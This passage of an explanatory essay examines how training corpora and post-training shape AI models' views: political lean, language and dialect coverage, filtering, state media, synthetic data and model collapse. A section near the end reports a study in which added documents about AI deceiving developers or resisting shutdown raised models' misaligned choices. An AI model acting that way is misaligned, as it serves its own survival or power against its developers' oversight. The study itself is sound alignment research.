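The experiment was based on the assumption that each issue had two sides. For cases where that isn't obvious, Stray and colleagues propose a rule from the mathematics of fair representation. If an answer has room for k positions and the population has n people, the rule guarantees a place to any group of at least n/k people with similar enough views. The quality of the argument for a position doesn't affect whether it qualifies.

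In the town of 100, an answer with room for three positions guarantees a place to groups of 34 or more, so only the people who want the street closed are sure to be included. With room for four, the threshold falls to 25, and the 30 who want it open are sure to be included too. The ten who favour market days are guaranteed a place only when the answer has room for ten positions, and the larger groups could then fill most of that space with variations on their own views. A shorter answer may still mention market days, but the rule doesn't require it.

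Dryzek and Niemeyer would have given that view a spokesperson no matter how few people held it. Selecting views by how many people hold them spares a user an endless list of eccentric positions, and it doesn't depend on a developer's opinion of which arguments are respectable. But it would have kept an idea such as sexual harassment out of the answer until enough people had the concept, when they least needed the answer to include it.

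Once a position is included, the number of people who hold it stops mattering. If 90 people are on one side and 10 on the other, the chosen answer is still the one that both sides approve of equally, so each member of the smaller group has nine times as much influence as each member of the larger one. Stray and colleagues make this point partly in reply to critics who say that treating unequal groups equally preserves the inequality. They add that people often dispute which side has more power, and that openly favouring one would drive the other to a different source of information. Another objection is that repeating terrible ideas spreads them. Stray and colleagues answer that an idea with enough believers to cause a public controversy is no longer fringe, and that a faction shut out of democratic debate is likely to attack democracy. They make an exception for things like incitement to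 imminent violence.

### What later training has to work with

The web has an enormous amount of writing from every side of all 20 issues in the study. A model can write a decent paragraph for or against gun control because it has seen thousands. The instruction to include the market-day view would work much less well if the model had read only two documents in favour of it. The model might leave the view out, or give plausible-sounding reasons that nobody in the town has ever given.

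A developer can't leave everything until after pretraining. It can supply missing views through example answers or let the assistant search the web, but both work only if someone has written the view down and the developer or the search engine finds it. Supporters of late defaults already say that the corpus should be broad. To be consistent, they should also care whether it is broad enough on subjects that few people write about. The arguments for a fair share support a similar position, that the corpus should include a minimum of each view.

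Preference training also exaggerates majorities, as the earlier example with rewards showed. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out by how much. For two competing answers, the ideal result is

new odds = old odds × (raters for ÷ raters against)^k,

where k is between 10 and 100 at the usual settings. If the base model is evenly split and 80 percent of raters prefer one answer, then with k = 10 the finished model gives that answer 99.9999 percent of the time.

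In the town, the base model would lean toward leaving the street open by 150 documents to 60, because opponents of closing it wrote so much. Suppose the raters matched the townspeople, with two in favour of closing for every one against. After training, the odds in favour of closing would be (60/150) × 2^10, or about 410 to 1. Training would have removed the angry writers' advantage, as supporters of late defaults hope, but the view held by a third of the raters would appear in only about one answer in 400.

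Slocum and colleagues trace this to a single term in the training objective that keeps the model close to the base model and also keeps its answers varied. They separate these two effects so that developers can increase variety without tying the model more tightly to the base model. At one setting, the answers reproduce the raters' proportions, adjusted for what the base model already favoured. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, the best results came from a setting between that one and the standard method, since too much variety lowered quality. Some exaggeration may even help, because raters disagreed 37 percent of the time in the dataset they used, and researchers think much of that disagreement was random error, which a majority vote reduces.

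The harm from the exaggeration depends on which of the three goals a developer has. It defeats the goal of matching a population's views. It does much less harm if raters can choose an answer that sets out the case for each side, because most people on both sides may prefer that answer, and training would then exaggerate a preference for balance.

### Who writes the rules

The people who draft these documents work for a handful of companies. OpenAI says it writes the Spec itself. Any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and staff from across the company approve the final version. OpenAI also acknowledges that deciding what counts as "helpful and safe" inherently involves value judgments, and that a more intelligent model wouldn't settle the question. One reason it gives for writing rules is that other people can then argue with them.

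An earlier version of the Spec asked models to represent "significant viewpoints from reliable sources", which gives whoever applies it wide discretion over which viewpoints are significant and which sources are reliable. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* made a similar point about the Spec's phrase "important context", which it found especially hard to pin down for the kind of answers that some conservatives had criticised. Publishing the rules also does little to constrain a company, since it can rewrite them or use different ones for models it keeps internal.

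One remedy is to let the public write some of the rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran Collective Constitutional AI, an exercise in which about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for an AI system and voted on one another's proposals. They voted through Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote. The organisers kept the proposals with enough support across the groups, merged duplicates and trained a small model on the resulting constitution. The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half and put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. The model did as well as a comparison model on tests of language and mathematics, and showed less social bias.

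The method keeps only rules that the groups agree on, so it works best for rules about how to handle disputes. People who disagree about abortion can agree that an assistant should describe both positions fairly, but they won't agree on a rule about abortion itself. The organisers also had considerable power, because they chose whom to ask, how much agreement was enough and how to word the final principles.

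OpenAI later ran pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules and examples of model behaviour. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that some of their feedback led to changes, but that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck in the October 2026 version. This is consultation on Arnstein's ladder, because OpenAI decides what to do with the replies. The shopkeeper could at least send a reply, whereas she had no say in the crawl that copied her post.

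## Whose views today's corpora contain

Arguments for and against balancing the corpus depend on what it contains now. The leading companies do not publish their corpora, so nobody outside them can check this for the most popular assistants. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on English-language models to see how each developer had removed harmful text. The reports on GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3 did not mention this filtering, and Google's report on its Gemma models covered it in a few general sentences. Developers are disclosing less over time.

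Researchers therefore study the corpora they can download, such as Dolma 3 (the pretraining mix for Olmo 3), FineWeb, and the older C4, RefinedWeb and The Pile. Most of these consist largely of Common Crawl pages. They are probably a fair guide to the web text in a commercial corpus, but a poor one to the licensed books, private conversations and commissioned examples that a company may add.

### Left and right

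The most detailed count of political content in training data comes from *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* by Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, first posted in September 2025 and since revised. They randomly sampled 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from each of four other datasets, and used all of a sixth, smaller one. They excluded collections of code and mathematics, and any text that wasn't in English.

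Two mid-sized language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with Gemma deciding when they disagreed. "Neutral" meant that a document had no evident lean, so a soup recipe and a centrist editorial would both get that label.

| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
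| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3 supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3 preference optimisation | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Most documents have no political leaning. In Dolma 3, 94 percent are neutral. The post-training sets contain even less political content, but that content is more lopsided. Of the 144,927 fine-tuning examples in the sample, only 523 leaned right.

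The classifier misses left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher than those in the table. On 2,923 news articles that people had already labelled, it found 75 percent of the right-leaning articles and 59 percent of the left-leaning ones. It did better on documents from the Dolma corpus, finding 89 percent of the right-leaning documents and 81 percent of the left-leaning ones.

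It is harder to judge how often the classifier gives neutral text a political label. It did so for 14 percent of the neutral news articles. Its error rate must be lower on ordinary web pages, because it gave a political label to only 6 percent of Dolma 3 in total. But neutral documents are so numerous that mislabelling just 1 percent of them would produce about a sixth of all its political labels. Ceron and colleagues also counted articles from news outlets with a known leaning, a cruder check that needed no classifier, and found the same imbalance in Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb.

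The overall ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents in a corpus can hide large differences between subjects. Left-leaning documents more often discussed minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones more often discussed taxation, Christianity and gun laws. Dolma 3 has 1.77 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, but the balance of its text on guns could be different.

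### Do models lean the way their corpora do?

Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions in each dataset with the answers of the model trained on it. They used eight policy issues, including migration, social welfare, environmental protection, and law and order. For the data, a further model judged whether each political document supported or opposed a policy. The score was

(supporting − opposing) ÷ (supporting + opposing),

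which runs from −1 to 1. For the models, they took 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, such as one about free childcare. They put each statement to a model in 72 different wordings and sampled 30 answers to each, which gave 2,160 answers per statement.

The datasets and the models mostly leaned the same way. They favoured more welfare and environmental protection, opposed restricting migration, and had only weak leanings on law and order. Across seven pairs of a model and a dataset, the average correlation was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlations ranged from 0.66, for Pythia and The Pile, to 0.96, for Olmo 3 after supervised fine-tuning. The Pythia correlation was not statistically significant because the model gave so many unusable answers.

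These correlations are imprecise because each uses only eight points, one per issue. For the Olmo 3 base model and Dolma 3, the estimate was 0.92, with a plausible range of 0.62 to 0.99.

A correlation also doesn't show that the corpus caused the model's leanings, as Ceron and colleagues acknowledge. The four pretraining corpora have such similar positions (an average correlation of 0.96) that Olmo 3's answers would probably match The Pile's almost as well as Dolma 3's, even though Olmo 3 wasn't trained on The Pile. The result fits the idea that models absorb a general lean of the English-language web, but it is weak evidence that changing one corpus would change the model trained on it.

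The ratios also don't show a departure from neutrality, because nobody has defined the neutral baseline. It could be one left-leaning document for each right-leaning one, the ratio among voters, or the ratio among people who write. Each would give a different answer, and the answers would also vary by country, since a position that counts as left-leaning in the United States may be mainstream in Norway. If more pages support environmental protection because more people do, a corpus that leans that way is proportional. Ceron and colleagues want developers to document what their data contain, so that other people can trace a model's behaviour to its source. They do not call for an equal balance of left and right.

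### Languages and speakers

Language is easier to measure than political leaning. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that 40.6 percent of pages in Common Crawl's July 2026 crawl were mainly in English, 1.3 percent in Turkish, 0.70 percent in Persian and 0.65 percent in Arabic. Wanyoike (2026) reports in *The most spoken languages worldwide* that English has 1.52 billion speakers and Arabic 335 million. English therefore has about 4.5 times as many speakers as Arabic but 62 times as many pages, or roughly 14 times as many pages per speaker.

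For other languages, *Apertus* (2025) gives document counts for FineWeb-2, the non-English companion to FineWeb. Set against Wanyoike's figures, they look like this:

| Language | Speakers (millions) | FineWeb-2 documents (millions) | Documents per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 312 | 333 | 1.07 |
| Spanish | 559 | 406 | 0.73 |
| Portuguese | 267 | 190 | 0.71 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 1,180 | 578 | 0.49 |
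| Arabic (standard) | 335 | 58 | 0.17 |

Hindi, with 609 million speakers, and Bengali, with 284 million, are not among the fifteen languages with the most documents. Javanese is an extreme case, though tens of millions of people speak it. Ziems and colleagues cite a count of 600,000 Javanese tokens in mC4, an older multilingual corpus that had 2.7 trillion English tokens. The Javanese text would fill about five novels.

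These figures have several weaknesses. Common Crawl's figures count pages, and a survey that counted websites instead put English at nearly 50 percent. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of language models, warns that Common Crawl probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya. Common Crawl notes that its crawls tend to underrepresent highly ranked sites, because its crawler obeys robots.txt and avoids overloading servers. Many people also write online in a second language, so an Indian shopkeeper's opinion might appear in English even though Hindi is scarce in the corpus.

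The text in a language may also come from only some of its speakers. Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation*, point out that many Indian languages have a formal written variety very different from everyday speech, and that training data mostly contain the formal variety. Kannada dialects also differ in their word for money, which is *duddu* in Bengaluru and *rokka* in Dharwad. A model could be trained on a lot of formal Kannada without learning who uses which word.

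In small languages, one institution can supply much of the text. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2 for pages from state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, funds or heavily influences. Such outlets supplied 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages, and more than half of those came from outlets under government editorial control. In Belarusian the share was 7.8 percent, again mostly from controlled outlets. Norwegian Nynorsk, Māori and Scottish Gaelic had similar shares, but there the pages came entirely from editorially independent broadcasters. (In Chinese, researchers have also found state-coordinated text beyond the state's own outlets.)

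### Who writes online

Researchers know much less about the people who write the pages. Ziems and colleagues cite evidence that an active minority of users produces most web content, and that these users come disproportionately from rich, educated, Western democracies. Few pages list their author's age, income or education, so nobody can weight a crawl the way a pollster weights a survey.

The Common Crawl Foundation is trying to widen its coverage, though its efforts don't reach people who never publish. In *Q2 2026 Update*, its director, Skrenta (2026), writes that the dataset should represent the open web in language, community and culture. Vaughan, an engineer there, reported that 67 volunteers had suggested more than 4,700 web addresses in languages other than English as starting points for the crawler.

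The people who use and rate AI models are an even narrower group than internet users. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with language models. English accounted for 76.3 percent of them, although it is the language of only an estimated 25.9 percent of internet users. Chinese accounted for 1.8 percent, compared with 19.4 percent of internet users. If developers train on chats like these or on the ratings that come with them, post-training will favour English speakers more than the web does.

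### What filters remove

In 2024, Lucy and colleagues published the AboutMe study, which examined how filters treat web pages by different kinds of people. They collected 10.3 million self-descriptions from websites' "about" pages, extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations, and ran the sites through ten filters for quality or English. Some quality filters in effect selected by topic, so an owner's occupation affected whether the site was kept. Some language filters failed to recognise English from particular parts of the world. Ziems and colleagues cite a related finding that filters modelled on Wikipedia and on pages popular with Reddit users favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

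These filters are several years old, but later work on African American Language suggests the same pattern. This variety of English, which many African Americans speak, has its own grammatical rules. For example, "he be driving" means that he drives habitually. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to look for it in twelve open corpora. Its share of documents ranged from 0.007 percent in RedPajama to 0.18 percent in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection. In FineWeb-Edu, which they used as a baseline because it keeps only educational pages, the share was 0.0009 percent, or nine documents in a million.

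Even these numbers are probably too high. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the texts the classifier had picked out of C4. Identifiable features of the variety appeared in 45 percent of the texts where the classifier was barely confident, but in only 23 percent of those where it was most confident. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

The readers thought 51 percent of the texts with such features in the filtered version of C4 were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written, and others were social media posts by companies imitating the style. The readers also judged about a quarter of the texts to reinforce stereotypes, but that figure is unreliable because they hardly agreed on which ones.

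Deas and colleagues describe African American Language as underrepresented compared with the US population. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because not all African Americans speak it and those who do may write differently online. The effect of filtering is easier to interpret, because we can compare the same collection before and after. C4's developers removed pages containing any word on a list of obscenities. Based on the counts Deas and colleagues give, this removed about 8 percent of the whole collection and 37 percent of the documents classified as African American Language.

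They then tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity or quality on web pages from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen were more likely to remove African American Language than what they call White Mainstream English. In a second test, on text from known sources, most of the filters favored transcripts of natural conversation over song lyrics and tweets. The web has very few such transcripts, so this result is not very encouraging.

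Adding more of this text wouldn't automatically help the people who speak this way. Deas and colleagues mention a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English. A model can understand a dialect without imitating it, but it needs authentic examples, which a corpus full of advertising copy and lyrics doesn't provide.

Different filters can skew a corpus in opposite directions. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven filters to samples from Common Crawl and counted sentences that mentioned well-known people. Before filtering, almost four fifths of the mentions were of men. A list of offensive words removed 4.2 percent of the sentences about Western women and 2.3 percent of those about Western men. A quality filter that compared pages with those popular on Reddit removed 33 percent of the sentences about Western women and 45 percent of those about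 Western men. Because quality filters remove much more text, they may affect the final mix more than harm filters such as the word list, although harm filters attract more criticism.

Filtering seems to preserve political balance better than it preserves dialect. Dolmino 3 is far more selective than Dolma 3, yet its ratio of left- to right-leaning documents is almost the same. Ceron and colleagues conclude that developers' choices largely preserve a corpus's political direction, though they change its strength on some issues. An argument written in polished English may have a good chance of passing the filters whichever side it takes, while the same argument in dialect may not.

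### What is changing

Measurements of past crawls may be a poor guide to future ones, because accurate news outlets increasingly block AI crawlers, while inaccurate ones still rarely do. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that the share of reputable news sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23 percent in September 2023 to nearly 60 percent in May 2025. Among sites that regularly publish false stories, the share stayed below 10 percent.

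Li and colleagues found the effects in FineWeb itself. Among English pages from state media, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Over the same period, state media fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of all pages. Together, these figures imply that the controlled share rose mainly because pages from independent outlets nearly disappeared. Independent outlets fell from 22 pages in every 10,000 to just over 1, while controlled outlets rose from about 14 to 18. Li and colleagues attribute the latest and steepest part of the change mainly to independent outlets opting out.

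These figures are based on the 2025 classification of outlets for every year, which exaggerates the change somewhat. Voice of America and its sister stations, for example, counted as independent until 2025. With the 2022 classification, the controlled share still rises from 33 to 82 percent.

Developers get some of the missing journalism through licensing deals, like those that give OpenAI's crawlers access to newspapers that block most others. The companies seldom publish the terms or the licensed text. Two developers who once started from the same crawl may now have quite different news in their corpora, so studying an open corpus tells researchers less about what either one contains. Licensing also favors publishers big enough to negotiate, while individuals who post on forums are unlikely to be offered contracts.

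The largest change is that AI models now generate part of the text. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), developers mostly relied on ever larger collections of scraped pages until 2024, and have since invested heavily in synthetic data. Wilson, Mair and colleagues report in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) that about 40 percent of the 10 trillion pretraining tokens for Microsoft's Phi-4 were synthetic. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens generated for the open model Trinity Large's mix of 20 trillion tokens.

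Most of Trinity's synthetic text, about 6.5 trillion tokens, consists of web pages that a model rephrased, for example as questions and answers. An opinion on the original page might survive this, perhaps in a blander form. It is less likely to survive when a developer generates a corpus from a small set of seeds. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a fully synthetic corpus generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Small models trained on it were more accurate about facts than comparable models trained on far more data, and they more often declined to answer questions about things outside the seed articles. But the views in such a corpus can come only from those articles and from the model that expanded them. The dispute over the high street would be absent unless one of the articles covered it.

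### How repeated training can lose rare views

When one model's output becomes the next model's training data, views that few people hold can disappear. This is part of a broader deterioration that researchers call model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Context Collapse* (2026), distinguished an early stage, in which a model loses rare material, from a late one, in which its output becomes narrow and repetitive.

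Suppose that 2 of 100 documents on a subject express a rare view. A model learns the proportions perfectly and writes 100 new documents, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of the 100 expresses the rare view is 0.98^100, or 13 percent. If none does, the next model can't bring the view back, because it was not in the training data. If the process repeats, the chance that the view has disappeared is slightly over 50 percent after five rounds and about 70 percent after ten.

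Chance losses like this matter less in a large corpus. A view in 2 percent of a million documents won't vanish by chance, though one that appears in only two documents easily could. But a rare view can also lose ground in a corpus of any size, because developers often set a model to favour its likelier answers when it writes. One common setting raises the odds between two competing answers to the power of 1.25. After one round, the odds against the 2 percent view go from 49 to 1 to 49^1.25, or about 130 to 1. The table shows the view's share of the training text over several rounds, first with no human text and then with fresh human writing as half of each round's text. The view keeps its 2 percent share of the human writing.

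| Round | Model text only | Half fresh human text |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.77% | 1.38% |
| 2 | 0.23% | 1.24% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 1.21% |
| 10 | practically 0% | 1.20% |

Human text keeps the view from disappearing, but its share settles at 1.2 percent, below where it started, because each round of model-written text underrepresents it again.

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) trained successive models on medical text. Without real text, the vocabulary shrank from 3,611 words to 62. Mixing in real text made the results much more stable, but generating more synthetic text did not help.

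The amount of human text needed to preserve quality and diversity depends on the material. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained small models in chains of 20 generations, adding new human posts each time. With tweets, quality and diversity hardly changed when a sixteenth of the added text was synthetic. Both fell further as the synthetic share rose to a half, then levelled off. They fell less with other datasets. Political leanings also shifted, and whether a lean grew, shrank or reversed depended on the lean of the human posts.

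Developers may not need new human text for each new model. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Entity Ranking under Iterative Synthetic Data Augmentation* (2026) summarises work from 2024 by Gerstgrasser, Kazdan and their colleagues, who kept the original human data and added each generation's output to it. This avoided collapse even as the human share shrank toward zero. Developers work more like this than like the chain in the first example, since they rarely throw away old crawls.

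*Context Collapse* cites a result that sounds more alarming, a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with the previous finding, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction, showing that accumulating data cannot by itself make successive models better. These theories mostly assume that developers use model output indiscriminately, but in practice developers select and check it.

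*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends that developers always keep a core of human data, however small. For rare views, the choice of human text matters as much as the amount. A core of encyclopedia articles and top-tier web pages could prevent a general collapse and still contain nothing from people whose writing the filters had already removed. Kovač and colleagues found that human text from one kind of site had little influence on what a model generated for another, so keeping all of Wikipedia may do little for a view that people express mainly on forums. New human writing is also becoming less independent of models, because many people now write with their help.

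## How far the mix of views in a corpus shapes the finished model

A corpus can lean heavily to one side without affecting what people hear from an assistant if later training overrides the lean. Alexander expects companies to override it on any subject they consider sensitive. Ceron and colleagues found that models mostly take the same side as their corpora on policy issues, but the corpora they studied lean so much alike that researchers can't tell from the match what caused it.

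The obvious experiment is to pretrain a model twice, on corpora that differ only in their mix of views, then turn both versions into assistants and compare their answers. Pretraining is expensive, so most researchers have tested one part of the process at a time.

### State media in Chinese training data

The broadest investigation, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026), comprises six linked studies of government influence. The team focused on China because its government scripts some news articles for newspapers to publish, which lets researchers trace the wording. They collected 530,694 such articles and added 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call the combined set state-coordinated media.

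About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl, matched wording in state-coordinated articles. That is 1.64 percent of the documents, and roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. A document counted as a match if it shared so many five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article that human readers generally suspected copying.

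The share was much higher for documents about politics. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions, 3 to 24 percent matched, with the highest rate for meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still have kept most of the matching documents.

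Commercial developers don't publish their corpora, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers gave each model the first half of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of them nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The phrases were therefore probably in the training data, though memorising a phrase doesn't necessarily make a model's answers favour the view it expresses.

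In the third study, the researchers changed the data themselves. They took Llama 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model from Meta whose training data included very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents. The first set was news scripted by the government, the second was unscripted news on similar topics from state-controlled outlets, and the third was ordinary web pages. They then fine-tuned every version on the same English instructions, asked each one 144 questions about China in Chinese, and had GPT-4o judge which answers were more favourable to the Chinese government.

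After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the first point tested, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original nearly 80 percent of the time. Unscripted news and ordinary web pages also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, as did the version trained on 64,000 web pages. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

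The comparison with unscripted news is the most informative because both sets of articles covered similar events under the same government's control, so the scripted articles must have contributed something beyond exposure to Chinese news. The effect also persisted after fine-tuning, although that fine-tuning was in English and wasn't aimed at politics.

A commercial model would probably respond less strongly than the one in the experiment. The scripted articles made up an entire extra stage of training instead of 1.64 percent of one, and the model saw them after the rest of its pretraining. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* advises caution because recently added documents tend to have more influence. The 80 percent figure also measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much.

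### The same question in two languages

The trained model's answers changed most in Chinese, and less in languages that share fewer characters with it. Waight and colleagues reasoned that if commercial models had learned from the same material, their answers too should be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. This follows because a model predicts text that fits the context, and state-coordinated text is common in Chinese.

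In the fourth study, researchers put questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that nobody could tell which was which. Nine research assistants then compared each pair. On average, 75.3 percent of them chose the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable to China. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8 percent, no better than guessing. When models acted as judges, the gap was wider for the larger model from each company. The Chinese answers were judged more favourable in 84 percent of comparisons for GPT-4o and 73 percent for GPT-3.5, and in 88 percent for Claude Opus and 69 percent for Claude Sonnet.

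The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. The sixth covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models' answers favoured its government in the local language compared with English. For the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little between the two languages or were slightly more critical in the local one.

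The researchers checked whether some languages produce warmer answers about every government. They asked about the United States and China in all the languages, and the pattern didn't appear. When they replaced English with Spanish and then Chinese as the language of comparison, the pattern held.

Other explanations are harder to exclude. Countries without a free press differ from the rest in many ways, and some of their citizens sincerely support the government. Critics may write from exile in English. A model might also guess where the user lives and give the answer that people there usually give, although it would still have had to learn that answer from text. Waight and colleagues concede that no single study is decisive but argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six. There is a strong case that text shaped by this control has some influence, but they can't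 say how much of the gap it accounts for, because measuring that would require training a commercial model without it.

The study also found hints of the same mechanism outside politics. A smaller test on vaccination schedules suggested that public health bodies can influence models too, especially in languages spoken mainly in one country. The mechanism can therefore spread useful information as well as propaganda.

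### Newer models

The models in the *Nature* paper were out of date when it appeared, so the team repeated several studies on current ones. Messing, a co-author, reports that across 38 countries, models tended to favour the government more in the local language where the press was less free (a correlation of −0.89 with press freedom). *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. All nine were more favourable towards Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

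Newer models also completed far more of the state-media phrases from memory, though changes in the test may explain some of the increase. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the researchers told the new models to continue the text without commenting on it and allowed them longer replies, but reused the old models' original answers.

Refusals complicate the comparison between countries. *Cross-National Audit* dropped any question that a model refused in either language, and refusal rates ranged from 2.5 percent for GPT-5.5 to 33.6 percent for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. If a model refuses mainly the most sensitive questions, its remaining answers may give a misleading picture.

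DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows why a gap between languages is an imperfect measure. Its Chinese answers about China were more favorable to the country than its English ones only 59 percent of the time, because the English ones already praised the political system. It was the most pro-China of the nine models in both languages. A developer could also close the gap by having its model translate every question into English first, but users would still get whatever lean the English answers had.

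### Text about how AI systems behave

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a direct test, because it varied the pretraining itself. It tested whether text about AI systems makes a model act the way that text describes. The study looked at conduct, such as deceiving developers or resisting shutdown, so its results bear on political views only by analogy.

They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. One learned from ordinary web text and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well when the stakes were high. The researchers then described thousands of situations and asked each model which of two actions an AI assistant would take.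 These are the shares of misaligned choices, meaning those that served the AI's own power or survival against its developers' wishes:

| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the synthetic documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

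The researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind for every situation in the middle column, so a model could do well there by remembering what the AI in the documents had done. The right-hand column is better evidence because it covers situations that no document described. The good examples helped about as much in those situations as in the middle column, while the bad examples made no difference.

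One percent can be enough to have such an effect, because a small share of a corpus can be a large share of what it contains about one kind of situation, as with the essay on a subject that only 300 other documents discuss. The filter that removed text about AI flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining corpus, about nine times as much text as the researchers added. That text included news, science fiction and much else, whereas the new documents described precisely the kind of decision the questions covered.

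The team then gave all four models the same post-training, with fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by preference optimisation. Most of the difference from pretraining remained. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made the misaligned choice 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model whose training data included good examples.

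By contrast, the increase in misaligned choices from the bad examples did not last. After post-training, the model that had seen them made fewer such choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to represent bad conduct clearly may be easier to steer away from it. When they added the bad examples only near the end of base training, some of the increase remained after post-training. An effect on a base model may therefore shrink or reverse by the time the model becomes an assistant.

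The good examples also worked nearly as well when they were added late. When they appeared only in the last 1 percent of base training, with a tenth as much synthetic text, the model made misaligned choices 15.2 percent of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2 percent when they appeared throughout. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit without retraining from scratch, though an outside author has no control over when in training a page appears.

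The kind of document mattered too. The team tried 5,219 stories about kind AI systems, which had much less effect than the documents about specific decisions. Plot and scenery take up most of the words in a novel, and the stories were also less like the test questions.

These experiments have limits that matter for political views. The questions offered only two options, and the team trained each version only once. The post-training was simple by current standards, and its safety examples mostly involved users asking for dangerous or abusive material. None of it targeted the behavior in the questions, so the result shows what persists from earlier training when later training is about something else.

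### How much pressure overturns a majority

The earlier formula for preference training makes it possible to work out when a lean survives. An answer's new probability is proportional to its base probability times e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is how strongly training pursues reward. For two answers, A and B, that means

new odds of B against A = old odds × e^g, with g = β × (reward of B − reward of A).

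In the high street example, the base model expresses support for closing the street (A) four times as often as for leaving it open (B). B overtakes A only if e^g is greater than 4, so the scaled reward gap g must exceed ln 4, or about 1.39. The table also includes a much rarer view, which the base model expresses 1 percent of the time.

| Scaled reward gap in favour of B | B's share if it starts at 20% | B's share if it starts at 1% |
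|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 40% | 3% |
| 1.39 | 50% | 4% |
| 3 | 83% | 17% |
| 5 | 97% | 60% |

The rarer view needs a gap of ln 99, or about 4.6, to overtake a 99-to-1 majority. That majority is almost 25 times as lopsided as a 4-to-1 majority, but the gap needed is only 3.3 times as large. A determined developer can therefore usually make the model favor the rarer view on a question, even when the corpus leans very heavily the other way.

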